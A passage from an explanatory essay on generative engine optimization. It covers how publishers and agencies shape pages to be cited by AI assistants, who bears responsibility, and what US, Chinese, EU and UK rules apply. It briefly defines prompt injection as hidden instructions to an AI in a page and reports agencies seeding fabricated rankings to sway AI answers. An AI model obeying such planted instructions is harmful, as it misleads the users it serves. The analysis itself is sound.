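The two samples are biased in opposite directions. Ray started with sites that had lost traffic, while Indig's lists apparently came from search results collected in August, which would exclude any that Google had removed by then. Both findings could be true if Google demoted a small group of heavy users and left most vendors alone. Indig also cites Peec AI data showing that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI features did not cite self-promoting lists any less. A page that loses its ranking in ordinary search may therefore still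 be cited in AI answers.

Automatic demotion can also demote the wrong pages. Suppose a search engine used Chu and colleagues' GEO detector, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pages. If 46 of every 1,000 pages were optimized, the detector would flag about 41 of those and 48 ordinary pages. Some of the 41 would also have been optimized through honest improvements. A developer could reduce the harm by demoting pages for false claims or copied text and ignoring how they are written.

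### Paying for original work

Developers could also raise the reward for honest work, which would help sources such as local newspapers stay open. If a newspaper closes, demoting other sources can't replace its reports on the harbour.

The effect of paying publishers depends on what the payment is for. If a developer pays for each citation, V, the value of a place in the answers, rises for everyone. Raising V by $200 a month would increase what the Heron gains by lying from $90 to $150. Dekel and colleagues' linear rule for sharing credit would help publishers' choices stabilize, but it doesn't reward truth.

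Paying a fixed fee to a newspaper that sends a reporter to harbour meetings avoids this, because the fee doesn't depend on how often the assistant cites the newspaper. But someone then has to decide who deserves the fee, and large publishers are easier to find and negotiate with than a blogger in Port Ellery. Others can also rewrite the newspaper's reports and present them as original. OpenAI's agreements with publishers show that developers are willing to pay for some content, but nobody seems to have tested whether such payments lead to more original work.

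### Advice that publishers will follow

Keeping ranking criteria secret can slow publishers down, but the models in the *CSP* contests and the students before them all adapted to ranking formulas they had never seen. Publishing a criterion makes sense when meeting it is useful in itself, as with making pages readable on phones, but less sense for the clues a spam detector relies on, since spammers would remove them.

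Google's guide mostly lists what publishers can skip: an llms.txt file, a Markdown copy, content broken into small pieces, and a special style of writing for AI. This advice agrees with the weak results of most rewriting experiments and could save publishers a lot of work. However, it applies only to Google Search, and Google has an interest in keeping publishers focused on ordinary SEO.

Another part of Google had sent a different signal a week earlier. On May 7, version 13.3 of Lighthouse, Chrome's tool for auditing websites, began checking for llms.txt by default, according to TechWyse's *Google Publishes First Official AI Search Optimization Guide* (2026). The check is part of a new category about AI agents that use a browser, and is unrelated to search rankings. A site without the file gets "Not Applicable", and only a server error counts as a problem. But Chrome's documentation says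 agents may spend more time exploring a site that lacks the file.

Ray asked why Google's own developer sites have such files. Google's John Mueller replied that a simplified copy can help AI coding tools read technical documentation, but called it a temporary crutch that makes little sense for most other sites. A web designer who runs Lighthouse on the Heron's page will see llms.txt in an official Google tool but won't necessarily see Mueller's reply, and may well add the file.

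Microsoft encourages GEO more openly. Search Engine Journal reported that Microsoft rewrote its Bing guidelines in early 2026 to cover AI answers, and that they mention GEO by name. The guidelines recommend one topic per page, with the essential information near the top. They ban both prompt injection (hiding instructions to an AI model in a page) and language engineered to trigger citations. A publisher has to work out when following the recommendations becomes engineering. If the Heron followed Bing's advice, it might split its page into three, which Google considers unnecessary.

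Microsoft also gives publishers the feedback that the Heron's owner lacks. *The AI Performance dashboard* promotes a service that lists which of a site's pages AI answers cite and which search queries led to them, and calls it "an optimization tool". *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* promises recommendations for changing content to appear in more answers. Such feedback could help honest publishers learn that travellers want to know about dogs, but it could equally help dishonest ones test their claims. It also makes all publishers' responses to Microsoft's selection rule faster and more precise.

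OpenAI discloses much less. Its FAQ, *Publishers and Developers*, says that any public website can appear in ChatGPT's search, but it gives no ranking criteria and has no policy on manipulation. ChatGPT tags its links so that publishers can count the visits it sends them. For ChatGPT's browser agent, OpenAI recommends adding the labels that screen readers use to identify buttons and menus. These labels also help blind visitors, whether or not the agent visits the site.

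Anthropic and Perplexity don't appear to have published comparable advice on how to get cited, which leaves publishers with advice from marketers who sell it. For example, *Perplexity Search Engine Ranking Factors*, a marketing company's blog post, notes that Perplexity has no official guide and offers its own list of "validated" factors.

Official advice changes what publishers do even when it is meant to calm them down. Publishers will imitate Google's example of a good article, and some estate agents will presumably start writing about sewer lines. The advice can also undermine itself. If most publishers believe that fake mentions hardly help and stop buying them, the remaining mentions become a better sign of quality. A search system trained on that web would give mentions more weight, so a fake one would do more for anyone still willing to buy it.

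## Who is responsible for the result?

When a traveller misses a ferry because an assistant repeated a hotel's false walking time, at least five parties may have contributed. The hotel published the claim, perhaps on an agency's advice. A search company stored the page in its index, the collection of pages that the assistant searches. The assistant's developer built the system that selected the page and repeated the claim. Public authorities decide what the law allows and how strictly to enforce it. One company can have several of these roles. Google runs both an index and AI assistants, while ChatGPT's search also relies on outside providers.

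Four tests help to judge each party: whether it contributed to the result, whether it could have foreseen it, whether it could have acted otherwise with reasonable effort, and whether it profited. Profit counts less toward blame than the other three, since a café that serves the stranded traveller profits from the lie but has done nothing wrong. It matters more for deciding who should pay to prevent the next case. How much effort is reasonable depends on the harm. Correcting a walking time takes the owner a minute, so she has no excuse for leaving it wrong.

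### A hotel at the top of its own list

Suppose the Anchor publishes "The five best hotels in Port Ellery" on its own website and ranks itself first. An assistant then tells travellers that the Anchor tops a list of the town's best hotels, without mentioning whose list it is.

The Anchor is responsible on all four tests. It wrote the list to win bookings, and it could have described its own rooms instead. Its best defence is that anyone who visits the page can see who published it. That defence is much weaker if the owner wrote the list for assistants and hoped they would leave out the publisher's name.

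In June 2026 a district regulator in Beijing announced a fine of 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) for Baifu Technology, a GEO agency that had promoted itself as a leader in its field. Baifu claimed a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate, according to National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026). It had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising, then paid intermediaries to publish them on many websites so that it would rank higher in AI answers. It had also bought the six plaques on its office wall, including one for the most influential brand in Chinese GEO, for a total of 2,400 yuan.

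Baifu's work for its 27 clients shows why agencies bear responsibility too. It had chatbots turn clients' material into articles, placed the articles across the web without checking whether they were true, and promised a position in the top three or top five of AI answers. An agency tests many pages and sees many results, so it can foresee the effect of a false claim better than a hotel owner can. It also earns its fee directly from the placement. Beijing Youth Daily reports that many smaller brands buy GEO because they can't afford advertising on the big platforms. That is a good reason to pay for help, but it doesn't justify inventing a market share. Baifu apologized and said it had harmed no client's interests, but it didn't mention people who might have read the invented figures in an AI answer.

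The developer of the assistant that recommends the Anchor didn't write the list, but its system left out that the Anchor published it, the one detail that would have warned the traveller. Companies are well known for ranking themselves first, so the developer could have foreseen this. Comparing a website's owner with the names on its list would catch many cases, and the answer could then say who published the ranking. Developers can also act on individual answers. Google removed some AI Overviews about liver health in January 2026 after the Guardian reported that they were inaccurate, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

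The index operator has a better excuse, because a list of hotels in Port Ellery is relevant to a search for hotels there, and a rule that demotes such lists may also demote honest ones. Public authorities share responsibility only if they know about a deceptive practice and don't act. They can't inspect every hotel's website, but they can pursue an agency that sells the same trick to hundreds of clients.

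### Two hundred honest hotels

Suppose that 200 hotels along the coast rewrite their pages over three years. Every fact they add is true, and no owner copies another's sentences. But they all follow what assistants seem to reward, and eventually their pages answer the same eight questions in the same order. The remark about the room that gets the morning sun is gone because no GEO guide recommended including it.

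One owner's rewrite makes the pages only slightly more similar on average. Suppose two original pages have a similarity of 0.4, an original and a rewritten page 0.5, and two rewritten pages 0.6. Each of the 200 pages belongs to 199 of the 19,900 pairs, or 1%, so each rewrite raises the average similarity by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. No traveller would notice that change, but rewriting all 200 pages raises the average from 0.4 to 0.6.

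One owner can't do much about it either. If she restores her old page, the average falls to 0.599 and she may lose bookings. In the earlier game between two hotels, an owner who stopped rewriting while the other continued would have fallen from 45 units to 35.

This is an example of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the outcome. Responsibility is even harder to assign among the hotels, because their owners never made a decision together and may not know one another.

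| Party | Contributed? | Could foresee it? | Could act otherwise at a fair cost? | Profited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hotel | Very slightly | Hardly, from a few answers | Not alone | Perhaps a little |
| Agencies | Yes, by giving many clients the same advice | Partly, by comparing clients' pages | Yes, by starting from what is unusual about each client | Yes |
| Assistant's developer | Yes, if its selection rule rewards the shared features | Yes, with regular checks | Unclear, because nobody has tested the alternatives on real publishers | Indirectly |
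| Index operator | Yes, if its ranking rewards the same features | Yes, by comparing stored copies of pages | Also unclear | Indirectly |
| Public authorities | Only by doing nothing | Only with data from the companies | Yes, by requiring checks | No |

Developers and index operators are in the best position to notice that pages are becoming more alike, because they hold records of searches, retrieved pages and citations. But ordinary SEO or the use of chatbots could also be the cause, so a developer could honestly be unsure how much its own rule for choosing sources contributed.

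### Free choices and predictable responses

One view is that only publishers are to blame, because nobody forces them to write for an assistant. This is mostly right when they lie. The Heron's owner may worry about her income, but she is still responsible if she writes that a twenty-minute walk takes three minutes.

The argument is less convincing when no publisher does anything wrong. Each owner may choose freely, but it is fairly predictable how 200 owners will respond to a reward, especially if their income depends on being found. Many news publishers, for instance, have lost a large share of their visitors from search. A company that offers a reward year after year can't claim to be surprised by the usual response. Publishers who lie are still responsible, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The hotel can be fully at fault for inventing a walking time even if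 the developer is also at fault for rewarding unchecked ones.

Developers can reply that they never asked for this content. Google even tells publishers not to write in a special style for AI. But if pages in that style keep winning citations, publishers will reasonably pay more attention to the citations than to the advice. What a developer can foresee also changes over time. In January 2018 Facebook may not have realized that rewarding comments would encourage political attacks, but by the spring of 2019 it had been told.

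A stronger reply is that no developer controls the drift alone. If ChatGPT stopped favoring pages with question blocks, hotels might keep them for Gemini or for Google's ordinary results. Attempts to encourage variety have also had their own drawbacks, so it is unclear whether a better rule exists, and a developer isn't to blame for failing to adopt a remedy that nobody has found.

It can still be responsible for looking for one. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, writing about clothes made in sweatshops, argued that people who take part in a process that produces injustice share a duty to change it, even if none of them is to blame. She argued that those with more power over the process should do more. Hotel pages that resemble each other are a much smaller problem than sweatshops, but the distinction between blame and a duty to act is useful here too.

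The duty of developers and index operators would begin with monitoring. They could regularly check whether pages are becoming more alike or less accurate, and test major changes to their selection rules before release. Agencies could keep records of what they changed for each client and stop recommending edits that don't work. A hotel owner would have no special duty except to tell the truth, since she couldn't reasonably be expected to monitor pages across the whole coast.

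Regulators sometimes have to judge whether such a cost is fair. In 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to give publishers more control over the use of their content in AI features. The CMA concluded that the burden on Google was unlikely to be high, partly because Google had already announced that it was developing such controls, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. Regulators could judge the burden of monitoring published content in much the same way, by considering what the companies already collect and what the extra work would cost.

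Monitoring achieves nothing if a company measures the drift and then ignores it, and nobody has established how alike hotel pages can become before travellers are worse off. Monitoring could also give developers more power over what people write. A company that decides hotel websites need more variety and adjusts its rewards to encourage it is making an editorial decision for thousands of businesses. Outsiders should therefore be able to see both the measurements and what the company did about them.

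### Google as referee and competitor

Google writes the rules on spam and decides who has broken them. Those rules now also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. Google also competes with the publishers it judges. Its AI answers can satisfy readers who would otherwise have visited a newspaper, and its hotel and shopping services compete with other websites for customers.

In July 2026 this conflict of interest led the European Commission to fine Google €460 million for giving its own services, including hotel and shopping results, more prominence than those of its rivals (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Digital Markets Act sets special rules for the largest digital platforms. The decision concerns Google Search in general. Google had proposed ways to apply the same principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode,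 and talks about these proposals were continuing.

A dispute over one of Google's spam rules is less clear-cut. Since 2024, Google has penalized sites that publish other companies' content mainly to exploit their own good search ranking, such as a medical site with a page about the best casinos. EUbusiness reported that the European Commission investigated because it saw signs that Google was demoting news publishers for carrying content from commercial partners, a practice the Commission considered common and legitimate.

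On August 30, 2026, Google stopped applying the penalty to results shown in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google may instead rank that section of a site separately, so that the section no longer benefits from the reputation of the rest. A Commission spokesman told Reuters that the old policy had "unfairly penalised publishers". In *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, instead presents the change as a loss for a policy meant to improve search results.

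Both sides have a point. A casino page on a medical site is a nuisance to patients but earns the site money, and Google's rule affected both. Google's conflict of interest is a good reason not to leave the final decision to Google, though it doesn't prove that the rule was unfair. Unlike Google's worldwide spam updates, the change also lets researchers check whether publishers with mostly European readers now carry more of this content than similar publishers elsewhere.

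Letting sites appeal penalties to someone outside Google would help more than abolishing spam rules. Google now offers mediation to eligible sites that dispute a penalty under this policy. In Britain, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features, and to be open about how it does so. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* adds that Google must provide a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually excluded from its index.

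However, new search features get a six-month exemption for experiments. The Professional Publishers Association told Press Gazette that this gives Google too much room to harm publishers before the rule fully applies (*CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*). Six months is a long time for AI Overviews, because most of their sources can change within two months.

OpenAI has commercial interests of its own, though it doesn't run a hotel search engine of Google's size. It has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, so some companies will pay it for attention while it mentions others for free.

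### Laws against deception

In the United States, the main rule on fake reviews is the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It bans buying and selling fake reviews, whether they are meant for people or for assistants. According to the FTC's guidance, the rule also covers agencies that act as brokers. If an agency sells the Heron fifty reviews by people who never stayed there, both the agency and the hotel can be breaking the rule.

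The rule bans businesses from buying reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, but its ban on fake reviews doesn't apply to a guest who is given an incentive to write an honest one. Someone who promotes a hotel without disclosing a business relationship may still violate the older FTC Act, which forbids deceptive practices in general. The Act could apply to some of the paid recommendations agencies offer to post on forums.

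The rule is also relevant to companies that rank themselves first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (2024), a business may not materially misrepresent a site it controls as a source of independent reviews of products like its own. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) says a website that claims to rank a type of product must clearly disclose if a maker or seller of that product controls the site.

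If the Anchor were in the United States and published its list on an anonymous site called Coastal Hotel Guide, it would probably break this rule. A list on the Anchor's own website, under its own name, is a harder case. Visitors to the page know who wrote it, but someone who hears about the ranking from an assistant may not. The rule's wording doesn't address who is responsible when an assistant leaves out a disclosure. The Heron's owner couldn't sue under the rule, because it gives private parties no right to sue.

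China has mostly applied existing laws to GEO. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026) lists laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights, as well as rules for AI services, and reports proposals for new clauses on AI "poisoning". Without waiting for these clauses, regulators fined Baifu and a small agency in Shenzhen. ITHome's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026) reported in October that the agency was fined 50,000 yuan for mass-producing fake rankings.

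Such fines may not deter many agencies. If an agency has a 2% chance of a 50,000-yuan fine in a given year, its expected loss is 1,000 yuan, which is what Baifu paid for its two newest plaques. Bad publicity may cost it more. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes China's voluntary standards for GEO services, which cover visibility metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation. The standards can help clients recognize a careful agency, but dishonest agencies can ignore them.

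Two competition law researchers at Nankai University set out how Chinese law might divide responsibility in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, 2026). They would consider each party's control, benefit, foresight and fault, which closely resemble the four tests above. A client who orders invented rankings would usually bear the main responsibility, and the agency couldn't avoid its own by calling itself a technical service. The AI company would be neither automatically liable nor automatically excused for citing a false page.

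Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi also explain why false advertising is easier to punish than manipulation of an AI system. An invented ranking can break the law even if no assistant cites it and no customer believes it. To show that an agency disrupted an assistant, a regulator would need evidence such as placement records and the assistant's answers collected over time.

In their view, truthful GEO isn't illegal in itself, even when a company repeats the same information many times. They leave open whether a company may flood the web with statements that are individually true but together misleading. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes judging GEO by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. The proportionality test might rule out such a campaign, but it would also be the hardest of the four to apply consistently.

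### Laws that might reach gradual drift

Rules against deception don't apply to the 200 honest hotels, because their pages contain no lies. The closest thing to a law on gradual drift is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", or harms their services could cause across society.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold for the category is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. The additional duties, which include independent audits, begin in January 2027.

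*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lists media pluralism, the availability of varied and independent media, among the things large services can put at risk. The argument is therefore strong for newspapers but weaker for hotels. It is unsettled how far the Act's duties extend to answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web.

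The law could at least make drift easier to study. Approved researchers can request internal data that helps them investigate systemic risks, and others can collect what is publicly visible in ChatGPT. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the law to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visits from news sites. But the law sets no limit on how similar pages may become, so hotel pages could keep growing more alike even if OpenAI assessed the risk and took modest steps.

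Competition law deals more with the terms on which Google uses publishers' content. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google had used that content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers or letting them refuse, according to Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025). SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) describes a second concern, that privileged access to this content could put rival AI developers at a disadvantage. In February 2026 the European Publishers Council filed a complaint about AI Overviews, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have reached a decision yet.

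Britain has moved faster. On June 3, 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and the fine-tuning of AI models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI answers. It has until early March 2027 to make all the changes and must publish compliance reports every six months during the first year.

These measures may give publishers a better chance of being paid, but they don't require assistants to reward accurate or varied pages. Like blocking crawlers, opting out could leave Google's AI answers more dependent on publishers with something to sell.
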